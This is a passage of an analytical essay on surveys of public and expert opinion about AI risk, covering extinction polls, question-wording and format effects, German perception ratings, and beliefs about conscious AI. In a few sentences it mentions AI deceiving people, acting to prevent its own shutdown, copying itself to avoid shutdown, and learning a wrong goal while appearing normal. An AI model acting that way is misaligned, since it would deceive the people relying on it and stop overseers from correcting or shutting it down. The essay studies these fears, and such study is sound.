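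If people mostly repeat what is in the news, their answers should have changed sharply that month. Only a question asked in the same words before and after can show whether that happened. Quinnipiac's 73% in September is 28 points higher than YouGov's 45% in April, and *Politico*'s 63% is 36 points higher than *The Argument*'s 27%, but neither gap shows a change in opinion because the polls asked different questions.

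Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up from 44% in April 2025. At the end of September the figure was 53%. The rise came before the resignation, and the figure did not rise further after a month of warnings about extinction. However, people can become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about how AI affects daily life.

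Some evidence suggests that concern is rising. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A rise could be consistent with Quinnipiac's flat result, because a question about the risks of AI in general is closer to the news stories than a question about daily life.

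YouGov's question about the end of humanity would be a better test. Among liberals, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. But these figures are more than three years apart, so they can't show how much of the liberals' rise came in September. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 people the same AI questions in February–March and again in June–July. Those two waves would make a good baseline for a third after the resignation. Such series are scarce, and Our World in Data notes that most surveys on AI give only a snapshot.

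Even a clear jump in September wouldn't have shown that people were responding to reasons. An insider's resignation is better evidence than a film star's fears, because insiders know things that outsiders don't and this one gave up a job. But an estimate of "above 10%" contains no argument to examine. In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. People can think someone sincere and still not trust them, and those who distrust the companies may find the warnings more alarming for that reason.

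### Prompted and unprompted answers

All the questions so far ask specifically about an AI catastrophe. People name AI much less often when they have to choose among dangers or think of their own. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 43% of Americans were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. Two months later, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16% picked AI. More people picked nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%).

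From answers to an open question, which gave respondents no list to choose from, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI as a risk, about the same share as would name natural disasters. It estimated that 58% would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons and 37% pandemics.

These figures can all be accurate. A person can be concerned about any number of dangers, and in YouGov's 2023 poll one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including an alien invasion. When respondents are limited to three answers, they have to choose between AI and other dangers, such as nuclear war. An open question also requires them to think of AI themselves, so it measures how readily a danger comes to mind. It is therefore a good guide to what people already worry about, but not to what they would consider dangerous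 if reminded.

People can report more concern about human extinction when a question names a specific cause than when it covers any cause. In the 2023 poll, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then named causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share about world war. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, though the list may also have reminded people of dangers they had overlooked.

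A smaller difference points the same way. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while 45% were concerned in the spring of 2026 that AI would. Since AI is a technology, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. But the gap is small enough to be sampling error, so the nuclear result is much stronger evidence.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

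The answer format can have a far larger effect than any of this. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside a forecasting tournament covered in a later section. Asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. When the researchers also asked for answers in the form "1 in X", next to examples of rare events, the same sample gave medians of 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

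The graduates' median estimate of the risk from AI was 2%, or 1 in 50, in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other, a gap of about 600,000-fold. For extinction from any cause, the higher median was 5% and the gap was 750,000-fold. By the same reasoning as for Colin's two answers in the first section, at least one of the graduates' two medians for AI must be wrong by a factor of at least about 775, the square root of 600,000.

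Either set of answers looks sensible by itself, so a researcher who had used only one format would have had no reason to suspect a problem. AI's share of the total risk is two fifths in the percentages and a half in the odds. The graduates therefore had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with the other dangers that might kill us, but almost no idea how large the total risk is.

Either the format or the examples could be responsible. Percentages encourage people to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, which is 300,000 times 1 in 30 million. To give the lower answer as a percentage, Colin would have to type 0.0000033%, which few people would think of doing, whatever they believed.

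The examples could pull people's estimates towards the numbers shown, an effect called anchoring. If Colin sees several events with odds in the millions, he may assume his answer should be similar. The examples might also help him by showing what a very small probability looks like. He may have typed 1% to mean "hardly any chance" and only now realised that events with a 1% chance happen quite often.

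The study can't separate these explanations because the format and the examples changed together. A researcher would need four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, with only one group of each kind seeing the examples. If the examples alone brought the percentages down to tiny fractions, we could attribute the drop to them, but we still wouldn't know whether they had informed people or misled them. To find out, the researcher could show some people examples of common events, such as rolling a six, and see whether their estimates rose to match.

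The low answers are not obviously more careful. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an asteroid or comet permanently destroying humanity's potential within a century at about 1 in a million. The graduates' "1 in X" median for extinction from all causes is much lower than his estimate for that one natural risk, which scientists understand comparatively well. That median is therefore probably too low, but this doesn't show that the 5% figure is right.

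The same percentage answers can also yield very different summaries. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability of human extinction caused by AI, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, meaning that about half of respondents gave that figure or higher. The high answers may not all be estimates. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people sometimes say "50%" to mean that they have no idea. An average would still count those answers as estimates of a 50% chance of extinction.

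Some respondents also misread the question and give a number that answers a different one. A misreading caused an error even in LEAP, a panel that makes forecasts about AI (described in a later section), so misreadings are likely among people answering an online poll on their phones.

### The charge that surveys promote alarm

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has argued that the wording of a well-known survey of AI researchers promotes alarm. He thought many of its questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already expect AI to threaten humanity's existence. If so, even researchers who rejected that viewpoint would have to answer questions that assume it.

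AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, gave random groups of researchers different versions of a question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% when the question asked about AI advances causing this, and also 5% when it added a limit of a hundred years. It was 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause.

This reply helps AI Impacts less than it seems to, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the version that mentions it should have produced the lowest median. It produced the highest. The forecasters in Istanbul showed the same pattern. Dietterich is right that wording can raise the numbers, even among specialists. But a doubling is small next to the graduates' 600,000-fold gap, and no version brought the median close to zero.

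YouGov ran a similar check on the public. Its first poll on the subject, of 20,810 adults in April 2023, found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. Before that question, respondents had read one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought these earlier questions might have frightened respondents. So YouGov ran a second poll that left them out, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and asked about AI alongside eight other threats. Ten per cent called it impossible, but 46% were still concerned.

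The second poll also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question included technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. Each version went to about 330 people, so a four-point difference could easily be chance, though a large effect would still have shown up.

So a few alarming words near the question probably don't create the concern. Dietterich's criticism applies more strongly to the question itself. Every version of YouGov's poll raised the possibility that AI might end the human race, so none could show how many people would have thought of it unprompted. Rethink Priorities' 9% suggests that not many would, at least in Britain. But pollsters can't find out what people think of a danger without mentioning it.

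### Whether these are opinions at all

For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. No such law existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. The political scientist Philip Converse had earlier called such answers "non-attitudes", meaning responses people make up on the spot because they were asked.

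Those respondents may have had reasons for their answers. Someone who distrusts the government may reasonably favour repealing a law they have never heard of. People asked about extinction by AI could likewise answer from their general feelings about technology or big companies, without considering the scenario.

In April 2026, 54% of Americans told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. Five months earlier, in the poll for Yahoo, 61% said AI was likely to keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Opinion may have changed in between, but it seems more likely that many people agree with whichever statement the pollster offers.

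The Yahoo poll is puzzling even by itself. More than half the sample thought AI likely to destroy humanity and 61% thought it would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 11% thought both. The two beliefs are compatible, because people could wipe themselves out with AI that is no cleverer than they are, but most of those who held both probably hadn't worked out such a scenario.

YouGov's April poll also asked how well AI performs various jobs compared with professionals, and how well it will perform them in ten years. The answers hardly differed. Forty-seven per cent thought AI was better than people at translating languages, and 45% thought it would be in a decade. For scientific research the figures were 26% now and 28% in ten years. The figure for driving rose more, from 14% to 22%. Such small changes are hard to reconcile with the 54% of the sample who expect AI to outdo human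 intelligence or think it already has. Perhaps many respondents gave their general impression of AI both times.

People also seem to know little about the arguments. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, just under half of adults correctly assessed AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly assessed its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. A campaign group decided which answers were correct, so the results should be read with some caution. But both abilities are central to the loss-of-control scenario, and a person who has never heard of them would struggle to pass the comprehension test.

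Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were little or no more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. According to Jain, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also listed AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% listed AI. The exact shares are uncertain because the figures are rounded.

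The poll's title goes too far in concluding that these voters don't care, because the question gives no date. A voter who expects extinction in three hundred years can sensibly put the price of food first, and so can one who thinks no politician will prevent it. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. That sounds right, and it means we can learn little from answers to the extinction question about what people would do.

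However, answers to repeated questions are steadier than we would expect if people were making up their opinions. MarketingProfs reported that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race was 46% in April 2023 and 36% in late 2024. It was 37% in March 2025, 43% that June and 45% in April 2026. The change from 43% to 45% is well within sampling error, but the rise from 36% in late 2024 is not. The share expecting AI to affect society negatively also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% the following April.

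Some results barely change from poll to poll. In June 2025, 63% of Americans were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 50% about growing dependence on technology and 46% about people meeting face to face less often. In April 2026 the figures were 63%, 49% and 47%. The share of workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI stayed between 34% and 36% in five polls from July 2023 to April 2026. People also worry about some harms much more than others. In the April 2026 poll, only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, less than half the share for any of the fifteen other harms listed.

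The ranking of threats also stays much the same when the polling method changes. AI came fifth of nine possible causes of extinction in YouGov's 2023 poll, which measured concern, and fifth again in its 2025 poll, where people picked from a different list. Nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change came above it both times, and were also the top three in Rethink Priorities' open question. In the graduates' answers too, AI kept its place relative to other dangers, though the absolute numbers were not stable. There is therefore good support for the claim that the public fears nuclear war more than AI, but much less for any claim that a particular percentage expects AI to kill everyone.

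Wording also seems to matter less when people know the subject. In August 2025, 62% of Americans thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and in April 2026, 64% thought it would reduce the number of jobs. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Answers to these three questions differed by at most nine points, while answers to the questions about catastrophe ranged from 27% to 73% in a single year.

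Most people know what it means to lose a job. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, pictures self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. He has a clear scenario in mind, set on a road he knows.

Poll totals can stay steady even when many people change their answers. If half of a sample answered at random each time, the total would barely change from one poll to the next, although many of those people would have switched sides. Converse found such switching when he compared answers the same people gave years apart. To rule it out for AI, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question twice and count how many changed their answers. National polls on AI normally publish only the totals for each wave.

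People's answers can also shift on subjects they know well. The share of workers who thought AI would reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% by April 2026. Their industries can't have changed that much in 20 months.

People who know AI better are no less worried about it, contrary to what the deficit view predicts. In the 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Age could explain much of this, since adults under thirty were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned and may well use AI more. People's ratings of their own knowledge are also a weak measure of what they know.

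The growing political divide suggests that many of these answers express real attitudes, though perhaps not towards the scenario in the question. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 they were 17 points apart, and President Trump was opposing calls for a slowdown. Both groups had seen the same three years of AI progress, yet their views diverged, as readers' views did in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment. A liberal who says that AI may end the human race could be reporting a considered view of the danger or expressing an opinion of Trump and the technology companies, and a one-sentence question with four answer options records both in the same way.

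## How lay people and experts rate short descriptions of future AI

A poll only about extinction can't separate fear of extinction from a general dislike of AI. Researchers can separate them better by having the same people rate many possible developments in several ways. Someone who rates AI judges as dangerous and AI jokes as harmless is at least distinguishing between uses of AI.

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 adults recruited to match the German population. They wrote 71 statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, most of them only a few words long, and gave each participant a random 15. Participants rated each statement on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. The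 researchers dropped a fifth scale, for harm to society, because its results were almost the same as those for personal risk.

The researchers converted the answers to scores from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral. A likelihood score of +18 means only that people leaned slightly towards "will happen", not that they thought the probability was 18%.

| Scale | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
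| Likelihood | +13 | Drives cars by itself (+69), criminals misuse it (+68), learns faster than humans (+61) | Helps us have better relationships (−46), is a family member (−43), has a sense of responsibility (−41) |
| Personal risk | +35 | Criminals misuse it (+68), supervises our private life (+67), determines warfare (+66) | Is humorous (−23), creates valuable art (−11), keeps elderly people company in conversation (−6) |
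| Benefit | −5 | Makes medical diagnoses (+32), promotes innovation (+32), improves our health (+31) | Decides about our death (−43), creates valuable art (−38), reduces our need for relationships (−37) |
| Overall value | −20 | Improves our health (+24), keeps elderly people company in conversation (+18), helps me with tasks (+18) | Criminals misuse it (−66), decides about our death (−51), supervises our private life (−51) |

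Only 16 of the 71 developments had a positive average value. But the overall averages depend on which statements the researchers chose, and many of those described threats, so comparisons between statements are more informative.

The ratings for "destroys humanity" are strange. People rated its personal risk at +42, lower than 27 other developments, including AI writing the news (+50) and running companies (+49). They rated its benefit at −29, higher than that of valuable AI art. The low perceived likelihood of extinction (−20) may not fully explain its risk rating, because people thought AI judges were even less likely (−29) and still rated their risk at +65.

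Careless clicking can't fully explain this either. Random answers average zero, so they pull every score towards the middle. Criminal misuse still scored −66 for value, so no more than about a third of the participants can have answered at random. If the rest had all chosen the worst answer for extinction, it would have scored at least as low. It scored only −43, so many attentive participants must have chosen a milder answer, even though the question told them to suppose extinction came true. Perhaps they dismissed it as science fiction, or didn't stop to picture it.

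### What the 96.4% describes

Brauner and colleagues also tested how well people's views of risk and benefit predict the overall value they give a development. They used linear regression, which finds the weighted sum that best fits the data. On the −100 to +100 scale the result is roughly

value = 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit.

AI medical diagnosis scored 20.9 for risk and 32.3 for benefit. The formula predicts a value of about 14 from these scores, but the actual value was 16. Across all the statements, risk and benefit account for 96.4% of the variance in value scores.

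Likelihood had almost no correlation with value (0.05). We would expect this from people who read the question properly, because how good or bad an event would be doesn't depend on how likely it is.

The 96.4% figure describes the average ratings of 71 statements, not the individual ratings of 1,100 people. About 230 people rated each statement, and averaging their answers cancels out most of their differences. For example, one person might think driverless vans are safe and useful but still hate the idea because they like driving. If another person has the opposite reaction, the two cancel out in the average.

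*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by the same team, compares people instead of statements. For the German public, the weights are then −0.361 for risk and 0.703 for benefit, and risk and benefit together account for 82% of the variance. But this analysis uses each person's average over 15 statements, so it still doesn't show how well the risks and benefits a person sees in one scenario, such as driverless vans, predict their opinion of it.

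The high percentages may also mean that the scales partly measure the same thing. Someone who dislikes a development can mark it as risky, useless and negative without considering each question. A technology can be both useful and dangerous, as many medicines are, but statements with higher risk scores tended to have lower benefit scores (a correlation of −0.52). Alhakami and Slovic found the same pattern for other technologies in 1994.

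Philipp Brauner told Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, that developers who want more acceptance might do better to highlight benefits than to reduce risks. The regression only weakly supports this, because it shows that people who see more benefit also rate AI's value higher, but not that telling them about benefits would change their minds.

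### How AI experts' ratings differ

*Misalignments in AI Perception* also gave the 71 statements to 119 academics who work on AI. The journal *AI & Society* published the comparison in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. In *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, Petrova (2026) summarizes the journal version as showing that experts are generally more optimistic than the public.

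The 2024 version lists the scores for every statement. On average, experts rated the developments as more likely than the public did (+25 against +13), less risky (+19 against +35) and more useful (+15 against −5). The experts' overall value score was −4, close to neutral, and the public's was −20.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
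| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | +31 | +42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | +44 | +57 |
| prefers certain groups of people | +67 | +13 | +62 | +38 |
| independently writes news | +81 | +56 | +70 | +50 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +46 | +49 |
| independently drives cars | +60 | +69 | −11 | +36 |
| improves our health | +69 | +20 | −19 | +5 |
| is humorous | +44 | −18 | −60 | −23 |

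The experts were more relaxed than the public about some scenarios, but they saw more risk in AI that discriminates, writes the news or watches people in public places. Their ratings of extinction were also more consistent with each other than the public's. They gave it a value of −81 and a likelihood of −76, so their moderate risk score makes sense for an outcome they consider terrible but don't expect.

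Brauner and colleagues recruited the 119 experts through their own networks and published email addresses, and 62 of them described themselves as having basic knowledge or being "well-informed" rather than as experts. Only about 25 rated each statement, so an expert score could easily be off by 20 points. An error of that size could explain the gap between experts and lay people on the likelihood of driverless cars, but not the gap on extinction.

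According to the paper's abstract, the public gives risk half the weight of benefit, while experts give it a third. This holds for comparisons between people. The experts' weights are −0.195 for risk and 0.623 for benefit. If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one sees 20 points more risk, that person's value score would be about 7 points lower. Between two experts, the difference would be about 4 points.

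When the researchers compare statements, the difference in how experts and the public weigh risk almost disappears, and both groups rate riskier developments more negatively by about the same amount (−0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public). But experts who find AI riskier than other experts do are only slightly more negative about it.

The paper tests whether experts give higher values than lay people at the same levels of risk and benefit, so its significance test doesn't show that the two groups weigh risk differently. However, the gap between the groups' risk weights for individuals is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

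### Whether disagreeing with experts is a mistake

If lay people and experts have the same event in mind but disagree about how likely it is, at least one group must be wrong. The experts are more credible when there is already evidence. Researchers have documented biased algorithms for years, so the public's likelihood rating of +13 for AI that prefers certain groups looks too low. Nobody has comparable evidence about extinction, and Brauner and colleagues warn that experts predict the future only slightly better than lay people.

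The gap also depends on which experts a researcher asks. The AI safety specialists in Field's survey would probably have rated extinction much more likely than Brauner's academics did. Both groups had chosen careers that reflect a view of AI. Brauner's data are from 2024 at the latest, so neither the experts nor the public could take later progress into account.

A disagreement about value need not mean that one side is mistaken. Both groups expected AI to destroy many jobs and gave this similar risk scores, but the experts rated it as roughly neutral overall (+3), while the public rated it as clearly bad (−34). The experts also saw little danger to their own careers, scoring that risk at −13 against the public's +15. A delivery driver has more to lose from automation than someone who builds it, so Colin can reasonably disagree with the experts here. Even the risk ratings can correctly differ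 from person to person, because the scale asked about risk "for you personally".

### Whether everyone pictures the same event

Some apparent disagreements between the public and experts may come from reading the same statement differently. Suppose Colin reads that AI "can no longer be controlled by humans" and thinks of the software that plans his route, which his manager already can't override. A researcher reads the same words and thinks of a system that copies itself to other computers to avoid shutdown. Colin marks the statement as likely and the researcher marks it as unlikely, but they might agree about how likely each event is. The experts also answered in English and the public in German, so the statements may have differed in meaning between the two languages.

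Many of the other statements are just as open to interpretation. AI that "decides about our death" could be a drone choosing targets or a hospital system rationing treatment. AI that "controls what messages we receive" could be a censor or a spam filter. An average rating can't show which interpretation people had in mind.

Participants also spent little time on each rating. The median time for the whole survey was 9.8 minutes, and it included 75 ratings (15 statements on five scales). That leaves less than eight seconds per rating, even if people spent no time on the questions about themselves. Brauner and colleagues accept that their method captures quick reactions rather than careful assessments and reveals little about people's reasons.

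Quick reactions may be enough to show that people prefer AI doctors to AI surveillance, but not that they understand what it would mean to lose control of AI. A simple improvement would be to ask a few participants, right after a rating, what they had pictured.

### What people notice when they answer in their own words

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe what could go wrong. Their study covers present-day AI, but asking for descriptions tests comprehension more directly than asking for ratings.

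The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, many of them based on real incidents. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for nut-free recipes, and Waso suggests one that includes a cereal containing nuts. Each scenario illustrates one of 12 types of failure. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked whether the scenarios matched their types, with four checking each scenario. At least three of the four agreed with the match for 21 scenarios. The researchers discussed the other three and moved two of them to a different type.

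In the summer of 2025, 960 Americans each read one scenario. About half read only the opening, such as a request for recipes, and had to say what might go wrong. The others also read about the failure and rated how likely it was. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

Among people who read only the opening, 28% of answers mentioned poor-quality output and 27% mentioned hallucination, where the AI makes things up. Very few mentioned developers collecting data improperly, people using AI maliciously, or companies failing to explain what a system can't do. When the researchers asked for opinions of AI's capabilities in general, 55% of answers were entirely positive. One participant called AI "non biased and fact based".

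Li and colleagues conclude that people notice failures they can see in a chatbot's answers but tend to miss failures caused by how a company built or released it. This seems right, but the scenarios may exaggerate the pattern. In one of them, a bored person asks Waso for fun places to visit and gets a real person's name, email address and phone number. A participant who read only the request would have little reason to think about data collection, even if they knew a lot about it. Most scenarios also put the participant in the role of the user, and people may not readily imagine themselves doing harm.

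People could also recognise failures that hadn't come to mind. Those who read about the failures rated misuse and careless use by people as the most likely, although the other group mostly wrote about bad output. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write their essays said this was very likely in real life.

People often named practical harms, such as punishment at school or work for using AI against the rules, lost productivity and legal trouble. Li and colleagues had to add categories for all of these to the existing list of harms they started with. They found that people named a wider range of harms than earlier research had suggested, perhaps because each scenario gave people a specific situation to consider.

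The participants were unusually familiar with AI. Ninety-three per cent used at least one generative AI tool, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey. They still rarely thought about how developers build these systems, so the general public may think about it even less. But people who didn't use AI were more likely to mention data collection, and one objected that AI relies on stolen intellectual property.

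This matters for loss of control because its causes are also mostly hidden. A system could learn the wrong goal in training and still give normal answers for a long time, so someone who judges AI by its answers might see no reason for concern until it was too late. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest that many people would need the danger explained before they could judge it.

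### Knowledge and worry

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey that did provide explanations. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI. All of them read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and 203 also read a longer description with examples. They answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

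People were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, followed by job losses. AI suffering came last and was the only item with an average below "somewhat concerned". Fifty-five per cent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% for its effects on their own lives.

Someone who worried about one problem usually worried about the others too, and a single general factor accounted for about half the variation in people's answers. A person's stated worry about superintelligence therefore probably partly reflects their worry about AI in general, or how readily they choose "extremely concerned" on any survey. Overall concern did not vary with political outlook, whereas concern about extinction did in YouGov's September 2026 poll.

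It did not vary with knowledge of AI either. The correlation was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero, and Travis M. found no sign of a curved relationship, in which people with moderate knowledge would be the most or least worried. But participants rated their own knowledge, and four of the 403 called themselves world-class experts.

In the German study, people with higher "AI readiness", a measure of how well they think they understand AI and can use it, saw slightly less risk (a correlation of −0.18) and somewhat more benefit (0.27). Age, gender, readiness for technology in general and AI readiness together explained only 6% of the variation in perceived risk. In the polls and in Field's survey of specialists, by contrast, people who knew more about AI tended to be more worried about catastrophe.

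These results may conflict because knowing about AI and using it have different effects. Li and colleagues cite research by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. In Li's own study, users were much more positive about AI than non-users. A measure like AI readiness combines understanding with confidence in using the technology, so the two effects could partly cancel out. As with nanotechnology, people may also use AI because they already like it. To find out whether understanding affects worry, researchers would at least need to test what people know instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge.

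## What people believe about future conscious AI

To test what people know about AI, researchers need to know the correct answers, and nobody knows them for AI consciousness. Other outcomes would be easier to verify. If Colin's firm replaced its drivers with robots, everyone would see the empty cabs, and any survivors of an AI catastrophe would know that it had happened. But if someone claimed that the software planning Colin's route had begun to suffer, Colin and his manager could agree about everything the software does and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

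In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that a language model had developed subjective experience. Critics dismissed the claim, but nobody had a test that could settle it. Some researchers have since proposed technical signs of subjective experience. However, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* notes that experts disagree about both how to define it and how to detect it. Bengio and Elmoznino, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), expect it to become harder to tell conscious systems from those that are not.

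So even a forecast with a near date may be impossible to test for accuracy. If Colin says there is a 30% chance that a conscious AI will exist by 2034, people could still be arguing in 2035 about whether one exists.

### What researchers and the public predicted

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The researchers had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Only 6% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, but the invitation didn't mention consciousness, so interest in the subject can't have attracted them. The public sample came from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for studies.

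Survey respondents read that a system with subjective experience has its own point of view on the world, which includes perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. They could reread the definition by hovering over the term.

The survey team asked for forecasts in two forms. Some respondents saw the years 2024, 2034 and 2100 and gave the probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist in each. Others saw the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the year in which such an AI would have each probability of existing. Everyone also gave the probability that no such AI would ever exist.

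| Question | AI researchers (median) | Public (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that one exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability that one exists in 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability that one exists in 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Probability that one will never exist | 10% | 25% |

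Estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the public put the probability for 2100 at 24% or less, and another quarter put it at 95% or more. In an earlier multiple-choice question, 24% of the public and 12% of the researchers said that AI would never have subjective experience.

### Whether the two forms agree

To compare the forms, the team fitted a curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises over time. They found no significant difference between the forms in the year when the probability reaches 50%. But that is where the two sets of answers happen to meet. For the public, the median probability for 2034 was 30% among people who had given probabilities and 15% among those who had given years. Both groups were at 50% in 2050. By 2100 they had separated again, at 70% and 97%. (The 70% differs from the 60% in the table, probably because the team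 couldn't fit a curve for 9% of respondents.)

People couldn't answer "never" to the question about years, which probably explains much of the gap for 2100. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that conscious AI will never exist can't put the chance that it will exist by any given year above 75%, so no year is a correct answer to the 90% question. At least half of the public put the chance of "never" at 25% or higher. The 2075 in the table therefore comes largely from people who had to name a year when no year matched their beliefs.

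The average answers are also consistent with each other. Among members of the public who gave probabilities, the average for conscious AI by 2100 was 58%, and the average for "never" across the whole public sample was 37%. These add up to 95%, which leaves 5% for the years after 2100. The researchers' averages add up to 90%. Neither total exceeds 100%, though either easily could have, and individuals may still have contradicted themselves. Even the twofold gap for 2034 is far smaller than the 600,000-fold gap that a change of format produced for extinction.

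The researchers' and the public's forecasts may match closely partly because both groups anchored on the dates in an earlier question. Before making these forecasts, everyone had answered a multiple-choice question whose options were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". When then asked for the year with a 50% chance, a quarter of each group gave 2034 or earlier, and about a quarter gave 2100 or later.

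### The AIMS surveys

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has asked about AI consciousness since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The survey uses the word "sentience", meaning the capacity for good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18.8% of American adults thought in 2023 that some AI was already sentient, 42.2% thought not, and 39.0% weren't sure. The answers had not changed significantly since 2021.

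The responses hardly changed in the next wave either. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a survey of 1,099 adults in November and December 2024, in which 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. When asked whether sentient AI was possible at all, 35% said yes and 25% said no.

The share of people who believed in sentient AI did not change between the 2021 and 2023 survey waves, even though ChatGPT appeared between them. This suggests that fluent conversation is not enough to convince people that a machine has feelings. People did start to expect sentient AI sooner, according to the Sentience Institute, and by 2023 the median forecast was five years away.

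That five-year figure leaves out everyone who answered "never". If five out of ten people answer 2, 3, 5, 10 and 50 years and the other five answer "never", the median of the numerical answers is 5 years, but the median of all ten answers falls between 50 years and "never".

AIMS respondents expected sentient AI by about 2028, while Dreksler's public gave 2050. The lack of a "never" option can't fully explain this gap, because the question that produced 2050 didn't have one either. The order of the questions may have mattered. Dreksler's respondents had to give a year for a 10% chance and a year for a 50% chance, and the year for 50% had to be later. AIMS asked people to guess how many years it would take. Some may have named the first year in which sentient AI seemed possible, and the AIMS answer is close to the 2030 that Dreksler's respondents gave for a 10% chance.

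The source of the sample also affects the results. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, the platform that supplied Dreksler's public sample. In this group, 11% thought sentient AI already existed, compared with 17% in the nationally representative sample, and they showed less moral concern for AI. Dreksler's public may therefore be more sceptical than Americans in general. AIMS has a weakness too, since *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) notes that the institute's similar survey on factory farming failed to replicate.

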